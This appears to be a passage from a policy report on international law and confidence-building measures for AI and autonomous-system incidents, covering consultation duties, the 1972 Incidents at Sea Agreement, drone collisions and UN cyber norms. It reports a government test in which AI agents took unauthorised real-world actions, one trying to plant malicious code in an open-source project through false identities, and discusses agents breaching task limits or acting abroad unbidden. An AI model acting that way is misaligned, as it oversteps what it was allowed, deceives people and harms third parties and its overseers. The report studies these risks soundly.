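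"Reason to believe" is harder to apply to AI than to a rocket launch, because a developer often cannot predict what an agent will do. The Partnership on AI's staff note that a state usually answers only for foreseeable harm, which an agent's actions may not be. Intent and knowledge are also difficult to establish when a system is opaque, according to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026). But a developer that cannot foresee a particular act can often estimate how frequently something of the kind will happen. Suppose that one run in 10,000 ends with the agent inside a foreign critical system. If p is that rate and n is the number of runs, the chance of at least one intrusion is:

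P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an intrusion, the chance of at least one is about 1% for 100 runs, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99% for 50,000. A developer planning 50,000 runs therefore has reason to expect an intrusion, although it cannot predict where or when. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so intrusions would probably be clustered, with fewer projects causing any but some causing many at once. Either way, the clause should apply to the project as a whole, because each run looks harmless by itself.

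A government could still avoid the duty by never asking whether it applies. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal for governments to notify their legislatures of certain military uses of AI, addresses the same loophole. An executive can avoid notification by declining to make the finding that would trigger it. The paper therefore proposes tying notification to the authorisation of an operation, and draws on a Canadian model in which a government that invokes an exclusion must give its reasons. The illustrative clause could likewise require an official who approves a risky test to record why consultation was unnecessary. The government would keep the record domestically but could produce it after an incident.

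Consultation also requires knowing which states to consult. Before a satellite launch, operators can usually work out whose spacecraft are nearby, but an AI agent on the internet might reach a system in any country. If a developer can identify the states at risk, its government should consult them early enough for their answers to change the plan, as the Chagos tribunal expected of Britain. If the developer cannot identify them, the practical substitute is a general notice to all parties, with a telephone number that is staffed day and night. Governments would conduct the consultations because the duty binds them, but they would need the developer's engineers to take part.

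Several states may have to take part, because a company in one country can train a model that a firm in a second country runs on servers in a third. It seems reasonable for the developer's state to be responsible for testing and release, and the operator's state for use. Space law has a similar problem, since states have never fully agreed on which of them must supervise a company that works across borders.

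The duty would reach private firms only through national law. A government could require a licence for testing agents with hacking skills on the open internet, oblige firms to keep logs, and fine those that fail to report an intrusion. The Council of Europe's AI convention would not achieve this for most relevant activities because, as Villalobos and Maas point out, it makes exceptions for private actors, national security and defence. In October 2026, three US federal agencies took a small step by publishing voluntary practices on "control incidents", which are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task without being told to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these practices as aimed mainly at the training and evaluation of advanced agents. A legislature could adopt the definition and make reporting compulsory.

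### Three hypothetical activities

Suppose a developer in state A wants to run an agent thousands of times on cybersecurity tasks, with access to the live internet. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test of this kind, and Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary products, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do.

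Due regard would require the developer to try the agent in a closed environment first, block its access to known government and utility networks, and have someone watching who can stop it. It would still allow the live test, because a closed environment may not reveal what an agent can do, and other states also benefit from learning this. Full consultation is impossible because nobody knows which state the agent might affect. A's government could instead publish a notice with the test dates and a label that the agent attaches to its traffic. If B then found the agent in its grid, it could match the label to the notice within minutes. An attacker could copy the label, so B would still want A to prove its claim by shutting the agent down.

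The malicious code shows a gap in the clause. An open-source project is not a critical system, but a utility may build its software on that project's code. An agent that corrupted the project would not have interfered with any critical system that day, though the corrupted code could affect dozens of grids a month later.

The clause works less well for a military that fields automated cyber defence. Suppose criminals attack A through computers they hijacked in a hospital in B, and A's system traces the attack to the hospital and shuts down its network. Van Benthem raises a similar case, in which a defensive AI mounts an operation abroad without its deployers' knowledge, and asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty depends on intent. The illustrative clause avoids that problem because A's military built a system that could act on foreign machines, and so had reason to believe from the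 outset that the system might hit a protected one.

Nobody can consult in the seconds before an automated response. A contributor to War on the Rocks makes this criticism of Article IX, whose drafters assumed that operators would have time to talk, because some satellites now change orbit automatically to avoid collisions. The governments could only discuss the system in advance. They could agree, for example, that it will disconnect A's own networks at once but wait for a human decision before it affects anything abroad. Sisson proposes a version of this limit for the most sensitive targets. A's military would probably resist, because attackers could then use foreign hospitals as cover, and because disclosing the system's limits helps an enemy plan around them.

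*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* exempts all defensive tools from the duty to notify, so that the duty does not discourage states from defending themselves. That is reasonable for a tool that stays within its owner's network. But if a defensive tool can disable computers in another country, people there will experience its use as an attack. Exempting anything its owner calls defensive would therefore exclude the systems most likely to cause a dangerous mistake.

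In the third case, a company in A sells B's power utility an AI system that balances supply and demand, and keeps remote access to install updates. Because the utility has agreed to this, ordinary operation is not interference. Then a failed update cuts power to a province. B's cabinet knows that the software caused the outage and that engineers in A can access it, and it may suspect that A's government used the company to gain access to the grid.

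Due regard would mean testing each update on a simulated grid, agreeing with the utility when to install it, and making sure that the utility's staff can take control by hand. Consultation is far easier than in the other two cases because the utility is a customer with a contract. The two governments could agree in advance how the company would open its logs after a failure. B's neighbours are harder to deal with because they have agreed to nothing. Power grids often cross borders, so a failure in B can spread to C, and A would have to consult C as well. A also can't promise much about how the system will behave if the company lets the utility run and alter its own copy of the software.

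### Objections and replies

Lawyers could dispute almost every word of the clause, starting with "due regard". UNIDIR describes a strict reading from the law of the sea, under which states must refrain from any act that might adversely affect others' use of a domain. Applied to the internet, this reading would prohibit most AI agents. The Chagos tribunal's approach of weighing the parties' interests would allow most of them if developers took precautions. The parties could adopt the more lenient reading in a protocol and attach a list of forbidden acts, but the history of the climate protocols suggests this can take a long time. Until then, states would find the clause more useful for making complaints than for deciding how to act, as has been the case with Article IX.

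Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, especially for armed forces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes a partial solution in which a government would confirm that it had reviewed an operation and reached a conclusion on proportionality, but would keep the evidence secret. Courts and parliamentary committees already examine classified material in private. This approach works poorly between rival states because a legislature can question ministers and cut their budget, while a foreign government has no way to test a bare assurance. An expert body that both sides trust could examine the evidence in confidence, if they could agree on one.

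Companies would object that consultation could delay a test or release while competitors carry on. The three-day limit in the clause covers only requests for consultation, so negotiators would need a similar limit on consultations that a party starts itself. States could also consult once about a type of activity instead of about each run. Alternatively, they could let activities go ahead and require payment for any damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines strict liability, under which a party pays even if it was not at fault, and shared compensation funds for AI harm that crosses borders. Such a scheme avoids the delay, but the money arrives long after a government has decided whether to retaliate. Companies that are automatically liable may also keep quiet about incidents, unless the law reduces what they owe if they report at once.

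Finally, other states could hardly check whether a party complies. Scholefield and colleagues explain that treaty proposals favour thresholds of computing power partly because inspectors can look for the large quantities of specialised chips that training requires. A developer that skips a consultation before releasing an agent leaves no comparable trace, so breaches would come to light mainly when an agent turned up in someone's network. This is less of a problem for preventing miscalculation, because a breach that affects nobody cannot provoke retaliation. But careful states would take on the burden of consulting while careless ones avoided it. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to other parties' markets conditional on compliance, which could give companies that sell abroad a reason to consult but would matter little to a military.

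### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on threats than on duties. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival came close to using AI to dominate the world. The state might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if these failed, go as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage any state from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they advise states to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

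Sabotage of this kind is harmful interference. If Britain's view of data centres prevailed, the illustrative clause would protect them. A state would then have to consult the owner's government before attacking one, so the attack could not be covert. A government therefore could not fully accept both the clause and the strategy.

The argument for threatening sabotage is that the threat does not depend on goodwill. A state that expects AI to settle who leads the world will not give up its advantage just because a treaty requires it to consult, though it may hesitate if it expects to lose the data centre. The threat also works against states that have signed no treaty. But it can deter only what a government chooses to do. The company in the blackout scenario did not intend to enter B's grid, and a threat against A's data centres would not have kept its agent out.

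It could also make accidents harder to recognise. If sabotage became a normal instrument of policy, B might start the earlier calculation with a 50% suspicion that an intrusion was deliberate, instead of 20%. With the same rates of honest and false notices, A's call would lower that only to about 27%, and silence would raise it to about 78%. States would also have less reason to give notice, because a potential saboteur could use the announcement of a major test to time an attack.

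The strategy carries its own risk of miscalculation because governments must judge from outside how close a rival is to a decisive lead. An intelligence service that overestimates a project could set off an attack on a laboratory that posed no such threat. Consultation could let states communicate their red lines, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, and give the accused government a chance to show that its project is less advanced than its rival fears. But showing this would require the government to disclose some of its most valuable secrets to the state threatening to destroy the project.

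## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and its proposed extension to autonomous systems

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, usually called the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in 1972. It sets rules for how captains and pilots behave near the other side's ships and aircraft. Officers on both sides used these rules in their ordinary work, whereas no government has formally invoked the consultation clause of the Outer Space Treaty. Several American researchers want a similar agreement for drones and other uncrewed craft, especially those steered by software instead of a person.

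### The 1972 agreement

During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies followed each other closely to learn how the other operated. On 10 and 11 May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two countries' aircraft also flew very close to one another in the late 1960s, and their ships and planes made threatening movements. A captain who saw guns turn towards his ship had to guess whether it was a drill.

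Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the delegations then needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs held a practical discussion away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

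*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the main provisions of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must stay well clear of each other and follow the international collision regulations. They may not hinder the other side's formations, or any of its ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with great caution, and may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects near them. The agreement sets no minimum distance, but the parties asked a joint committee to study whether fixed distances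 would be workable.

Under other provisions, ships signal what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft, and each side normally warns mariners three to five days before any action that could endanger ships or planes. In 1974 the two navies adopted a supplementary code for situations that the international signals did not cover. A ship first sends a signal group meaning that the next signals come from this code, so the other crew knows which table to use.

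The procedure after an incident may matter as much as the rules. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, requires a prompt message about any possible violation and a detailed account within 15 working days. The account should include a chronology, a chart and, if possible, video, which the instruction describes as by far the most convincing evidence. Commanders must also report incidents in which Russia accuses an American ship. The navies exchange this information through naval attachés, the officers who represent them at embassies. The instruction says that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", which go through separate channels. An American admiral can therefore complain that a Russian destroyer came too close without accusing its government.

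Delegations also meet every year to review the past year's incidents. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that protects non-military ships from simulated attacks. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and through a long decline in relations with Russia. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a meeting in Moscow that July, and U.S. Navy (2021) shows the two heads of delegation at another there in May 2021.

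### Did incidents fall?

Most of the evidence that incidents declined after the agreement comes from people who knew the navies well, and there are few published counts. FAS quotes John Lehman, the American navy secretary, who said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than before the agreement. In 1983 he had said that this part of Soviet-American relations was "getting better rather than worse". Lehman spoke for one of the two navies and gave no figures. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, relies on a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones and concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them.

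The agreement may not have caused the whole fall in incidents, because relations between the superpowers were already improving in 1972 and captains may have become less confrontational as a result. But better relations probably don't explain all of it either. By 1983, the year of the false missile alarm near Moscow, relations were about as bad as at any time since the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, yet Lehman reported that incidents were still below their old level.

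CNAS says Soviet warships violated the agreement when they "shouldered" American ships in the 1980s. The best-known case, in February 1988, is an awkward example because the American ships had entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, and the agreement applies only outside territorial seas. The two governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there, and a rule about safe distances could not settle that.

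Several features made the agreement easier to keep. It built on collision rules that every captain already knew. Nobody gained from a collision, and a navy that harassed its rival could expect the same treatment. The forbidden acts were also visible, so each side could photograph them. Visibility mattered enough that the agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface. A submerged submarine depends on hiding, and neither navy was willing to give that up for safety.

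### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large drone flown by remote control, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The US European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) called the intercept unsafe and unprofessional. The fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it. One then struck its propeller, according to the United States, and the drone came down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. It also said the drone had entered an area Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine.

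The Russian pilots dumped fuel on the drone and cut across its path. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a former American submarine officer, says these actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. But the agreement defines "aircraft" as military aircraft that are "manned", so the fighters counted as aircraft and the drone did not. The duty to take great care when approaching the other side's aircraft therefore did not clearly protect the drone.

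In an earlier case, an Su-27 repeatedly flew close to an EP-3, a crewed surveillance plane. The crew felt turbulence after one pass and vibrations after another. American officials named the 1972 agreement among the standards they expected Russia to meet, Seapower magazine reported. The two encounters were similar but had different legal consequences because only one of the planes had a crew.

More general law still applied. In Euronews' *A reckless and unprofessional act* (2023), a Leiden University air-law scholar said that countries may fly drones over parts of the Black Sea, but not all of it. The law of the sea also requires states to use the high seas with due regard for the interests of others, and ramming a drone is hard to reconcile with that duty. But states can dispute how closed areas and the drone's mission affect what due regard requires. If a list of forbidden acts had mentioned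 uncrewed aircraft, the only question would have been what the pilots did. The United States released video of the fuel dumping two days after the incident.

Even so, CNAS judges that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so. This seems right about the harassment, which was deliberate, but less obviously right about the collision. A pilot may intend to drive a drone away and hit it by mistake, and an agreed minimum standard of care might have kept him further away. Nobody died and the incident did not escalate. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

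### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

Before the Black Sea collision, CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed a successor to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for autonomous military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through their militaries and perhaps keep a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but it would have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect. After the collision, Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) argued for a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Kahn wanted governments to settle the procedure before the first serious accident, so that they would have a way to avoid a conflict neither side wanted.

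The proposals regulate how a craft behaves because outsiders cannot inspect its software. A destroyer's crew can see whether a drone boat gives way but cannot read its code. The 2024 report covers remotely piloted craft as well as autonomous ones for the same reason. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains that the two differ in their software, which cannot be seen from a distance. Founders Pledge, a charity whose fund paid for the work, also expects many remotely piloted craft to switch to autonomous operation when they lose their radio link.

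CNAS's 2021 report adds that an ideal rule would punish whoever breaks it, and gives the example of a country announcing that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will return fire. If every state adopted this policy, nobody would have a reason to shoot. The policy works only if all the ships' software classifies the same acts as firing. For example, one drone boat might dazzle another's camera with a laser, which its programmers regard as harmless self-protection but the other boat's software classifies as an attack. The second boat could then fire, and both would still be following the policy. An incidents agreement would have to define the provocation as carefully as the response.

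The main proposals differ most in what a rival could check.

| Proposal | What it asks | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Uncrewed craft show lights, paint or a radio signal that identifies them as such | Whether a craft shows the mark | The mark cannot prove who or what is steering |
| Loss-of-control signal | The owner announces that a craft no longer responds | Whether the craft then behaves as if nobody controls it | An attacker can send the signal too |
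| Exclusion zones | Armed or autonomous craft stay out of agreed areas | The position of any craft it detects | Small craft are hard to find, and states dispute the most dangerous areas |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Only craft with people on board carry them | Very little from outside | It depends on trust |
| No blinding or jamming | Forces leave the other side's sensors and control links alone | Interference with its own craft | Militaries plan to jam each other in war |

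Autonomy is harder to mark than missiles are. CNAS notes in its 2021 report that fighter pilots already tip a wing to show that they are carrying missiles, which other pilots can see. Autonomy has no such visible sign, so a state must choose to display it and its rival must choose to believe the display. "Level of autonomy" is also vague, since one craft may switch between modes several times a day. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal. A mark showing only that nobody is on board would be cruder but more useful, because a captain who saw it would know that he could sink the craft without killing anyone, though some navies might prefer that he did not know this.

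A loss-of-control signal is the closest of these ideas to a duty to notify. Shugart wants the United States and China to agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue". The signal has the same weakness as A's telephone call in the blackout, because a state could send a drone to test its rival's defences and then falsely declare it out of control. But a claim about a drone is easier to check than one about software. The claim becomes more credible if the drone continues in a straight line, ignores jamming and runs out of fuel, and less credible if it turns towards a warship's blind side. The state could also make its claim more credible by giving the rival permission to shoot the craft down.

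Exclusion zones are easy to understand but hard to negotiate. CNAS's 2021 report suggests keeping autonomous craft out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes and areas that several countries claim. But a country that keeps its autonomous craft out of waters it claims may seem to be giving up the claim. Shugart expects neither Washington nor Beijing to accept permanent zones in named places. He suggests that they agree in advance on types of area where either military could announce, during a crisis, that it would operate only unarmed craft.

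The 2024 report recommends that the United States and China promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels. This differs from keeping people in charge of the decision to launch, because an uncrewed bomber could carry a bomb that only a president may release and still crash or be seized. The earlier report identified no nuclear-armed state that deployed such a craft, so neither country would give up much by making the promise. It would be hard to verify, however, and it would not bind Russia, which has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

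### Amending the agreements with China

The United States and China already have most of the texts they would need. They signed a memorandum on air and maritime encounters in 2014 and a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Both also follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014. Shugart finds the same kind of gap in these texts as in the 1972 agreement. The 2014 memorandum takes its definition of a warship from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and an uncrewed warship appears to have neither.

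The rules about conduct make the same assumption. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it does not mention blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link. It also calls for ships to communicate on radio frequencies that an uncrewed craft may not be able to use. The 1972 agreement goes slightly further. The Navy's instruction forbids intentional interference with the communication systems of Russian ships and aircraft, which would be a valuable protection for a drone if the definition covered one.

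Shugart describes three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could agree with China on short amendments that extend the rules in the same way. Or it could negotiate a fuller agreement with new radio arrangements, unarmed zones and the nuclear promise. A declaration can be made at once and gives others something to copy, but China might distrust rules that the United States wrote.

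Under the fuller version, either side could exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from everything except the nuclear promise. This may be useful, though it looks like a large loophole. A government that intends to use drones aggressively could opt out openly instead of cheating, which protects the value of the signals while the rules are in force. However, announcing the exemption could itself look like preparation for an attack.

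CNAS tested the ideas in a 2023 workshop. Participants played a crisis set in 2030, in which China was holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands, the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides had many autonomous systems nearby. The organisers varied the measures in place before the crisis. The exercise suggested that such measures might not hold in a full-blown crisis, when both sides may want to use drones to apply pressure without risking lives. This was only one exercise, and the participants Founders Pledge lists included American officials and foreign diplomats but no Chinese officials. The finding is consistent with an incident in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people over a drone was disproportionate.

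CNAS notes that Chinese warships have passed dangerously close to American ships despite the existing memorandum, and that China treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so it tends to cut them when relations are worst. American critics have a different complaint. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement: A Recipe for Disaster* argues that such an agreement would make the US Navy treat China's as an equal and could help the Chinese navy win a larger budget. That objection dates from a time when China's navy was much weaker, and it is less convincing now. There has also been some Chinese interest. In a 2020 article cited by CNAS, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended measures on military AI and pointed to the 1972 agreement.

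### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

Governments have put more effort into general principles than into rules for encounters. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Representatives of 57 governments, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action. Russia was not invited, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not sign, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

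At the same summit the United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It had announced no endorsers by October, but the State Department revised the text and published a first list in November. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration is not legally binding. A campaigner from Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" because it competed with efforts to negotiate a treaty.

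Under two of its provisions, states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and build in safeguards so that they can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. These measures would prevent some incidents, but the declaration does not ask a state to tell others when it has had to switch off a system, not even a neighbour whose radar has just picked up the misbehaving system.

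Support for the summits has since narrowed. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China, which sent a delegation, did not sign. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The document stressed human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. The two countries whose drones are most likely to meet in the western Pacific have thus both stepped back from even voluntary language. This helps the case for a modest bilateral amendment, which would not require a shared philosophy of military AI, but it also suggests there is little interest in new commitments.

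### Ships, drones and software

The 1972 agreement depended on ships being few and large, carrying flags and hull numbers, and having a captain whom an admiral can discipline. Uncrewed craft already weaken these conditions, and they can be small, cheap and numerous. CNAS lists ownership among the things a rival cannot readily verify, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries and companies operate some craft under contract to a navy. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uncrewed vessels to become smaller, stealthier and cheaper, and suggests that their poor fit with maritime law could contribute to unpredictable escalation. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that lawyers still disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a vessel. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the collision regulations do bind uncrewed vessels,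 but notes that sailors have always read the duty to keep a proper lookout as requiring somebody on board.

An AI agent on the internet lacks even a drone's physical presence. It has no hull number and can run in many places at once. When two destroyers nearly collide, both crews film the same encounter, but when an agent enters a power company's network, the company has its own logs, the operator has the agent's, and neither has any reason to trust the other's. There is no agreed distance for agents to keep, and often no moment of approach in which to signal. The threat of equal treatment is also a weaker deterrent. A captain who harassed a rival knew that his own ship might be harassed next, but a company whose agent strays into a foreign grid has no grid of its own that could be targeted in return.

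Supporters of an autonomous incidents agreement can accept all of this. They propose rules for physical encounters, which will continue whatever happens on the internet. The rules would require little of the states that adopt them, and a breach would be visible. Partial compliance can save lives. CNAS credits agreements between India and China with keeping guns out of their border clashes in 2020, when soldiers killed each other with fists and clubs. The agreements did not prevent the fighting, and trust between the two countries has deteriorated since, but a firefight between nuclear-armed states would have been worse.

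The procedures may also apply more widely than the rules about distance. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among European states, the United States and others, lets one government ask another about unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops around its borders, and Russia did not answer. The request did not prevent the invasion, though Kyiv learned something from Russia's silence. Rivals have therefore already accepted a shorter deadline than the three days in the illustrative AI clause.

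The 1972 agreement led to an even closer precedent for software, the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the two countries signed in June 1989. It grew out of a 1987 suggestion by Admiral William Crowe, the highest-ranking American officer, to extend the navies' approach to encounters on land and in territorial waters. One of the four dangers the 1989 agreement covers is interference with command and control networks. Under the provisions that Raynova reproduces, a side that detects harmful interference may inform the other side. If the other side finds its own activities are the cause, it must act quickly to stop them.

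This is nearly what B's cabinet needed on the night of the blackout. B could report the interference without accusing anyone or proving who was responsible, and A would have to look for the cause and shut it down. The clause has two limits that matter for AI. It covers only military networks, which excludes power grids, and it requires only the armed forces to look among their own activities. If a company's agent caused the interference, A's generals could check every system they had and truthfully report finding nothing.

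## The United Nations norms on critical infrastructure

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities protects only military networks and binds only Russia and the United States. For civilian systems, the closest thing to a shared rule is a list of voluntary norms from 2015. A United Nations group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote the list by consensus. According to the United Nations' *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* (2021), all UN members then agreed to be guided by the group's report.

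In 2013 a UN expert group added mistaken attribution and unintended escalation to its list of threats, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026). In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), a later group wrote that states were right to fear "destabilizing misperceptions", because attacks happen quickly and are hard to trace.

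### Four of the eleven norms

Paragraph 13 of the report contains eleven norms, and lawyers refer to them by letter. Four of them matter for the blackout.

Under norm 13(b), a state that is the victim of an incident involving information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks) should consider "all relevant information", including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the harm. The experts also noted that tracing an activity to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In the blackout, most of the evidence B's cabinet has is addresses in A. In 2021, a later expert group explained the norms in more detail and included the results of talks between the states concerned in the information to consider. But the norm includes no standard of proof and no expectation that a government will wait for an answer,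 so a cabinet can comply by deliberating carefully for an hour and still blame the wrong state.

Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" involving ICTs. In international law, that term normally means a state's breach of its international obligations. Read literally, the norm covers a foreign intelligence service that attacks state B through rented servers in state A, but not a private company whose AI agent behaves in unintended ways.

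Under norm 13(f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. "Intentionally" clearly applies to damage, so accidental damage to a grid is outside that part of the norm. It is less clear whether impairment must also be intentional. If not, the norm could cover a military AI agent that cuts another state's power by mistake. A private company's accident is outside the norm on either reading, because the company's government neither conducted the activity nor knowingly supported it.

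Norm 13(h) comes closest to what B needs. Under it, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack, and to requests to curb malicious activity coming from its territory. B can therefore ask A to stop whatever is entering the grid. A could refuse on the ground that an accident is not malicious, but B does not have to know the cause before it asks. The experts added that states should have "due regard for sovereignty" when they respond, which here mainly protects the state receiving the request. They set no deadline for a reply.

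The experts did not define critical infrastructure, and invited states to publish the categories they consider critical. The lists can be long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary on the expert group's work, pointed out that the American list includes film studios, so North Korea's attack on Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure. It also argued that norm 13(f) added little, because the UN Charter already prohibits the use of force. That criticism is fair for an attack that destroys a power station, but weaker for one that cuts off electricity for an afternoon, which many governments would hesitate to call a use of force.

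### The directory of contact points

The 2015 experts also recommended that governments name policy and technical contacts whom other governments can reach about serious incidents. The UN's global directory of these contacts opened in May 2024. It is meant to give states a secure and direct way to communicate about incidents, including those that affect critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in July 2025 that more than 115 states had joined, as Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025) reported. About two in five UN members had not yet named anyone.

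In the blackout, B's officials could look up their counterparts in A and ask what was happening. Asking would help even if A knew nothing about the agent, because it would give A a reason to investigate and spare B from guessing what A's silence meant.

The directory only helps if the person who answers can find out what happened. It lists governments, and A's official may not know which of hundreds of companies was running the agent. To trace it quickly, A would need its own list of developers and operators with staff on call. In July 2026, Zimbabwe's delegate called the directory one of the UN process's most practical achievements and urged more states to take part in simulations, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). A simulation of an AI accident would test whether an official who receives a foreign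 government's question can reach the company's engineers in time.

### The Corfu Channel judgment

The claim that states have a binding duty to control harmful activity on their territory rests largely on a case about naval mines. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, but nobody could prove who had laid the mines. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had done so with Albania's help, but the court did not find this proven.

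In April 1949 the court held Albania responsible anyway, by eleven votes to five, because it concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. Britain had to prove that Albania knew, and Albania's control of the waters did not prove this by itself. But a victim usually cannot investigate inside another state's territory, so the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts reported that lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying.

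The court ruled that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching warships. It based this duty on several general principles, including every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other ...".

Britain also lost part of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty. B might similarly want to break into the company's servers in A to copy the agent's logs. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty, but the judgment gives B little reason to think that a search for evidence would excuse it.

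### Is due diligence binding in cyberspace?

UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces norm 13(c) to the principle of due diligence. The dispute is about whether states must follow that principle online or have only promised to try.

Ireland considers due diligence "a primary rule of international law", which means that failing to comply with it is itself a breach. It relies on the Corfu Channel judgment and on a 2005 ruling that Uganda was responsible for a lack of vigilance over rebel groups in Congolese territory that it occupied. Costa Rica believes that "this obligation applies online as it does offline". The ransomware gang Conti encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service in 2021 and of Costa Rican ministries in 2022. A binding duty would give both countries a claim against any state that knowingly sheltered such a gang. Estonia also believes that sovereignty legally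 obliges states to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm from their territory, according to *National position of Estonia (2021)*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

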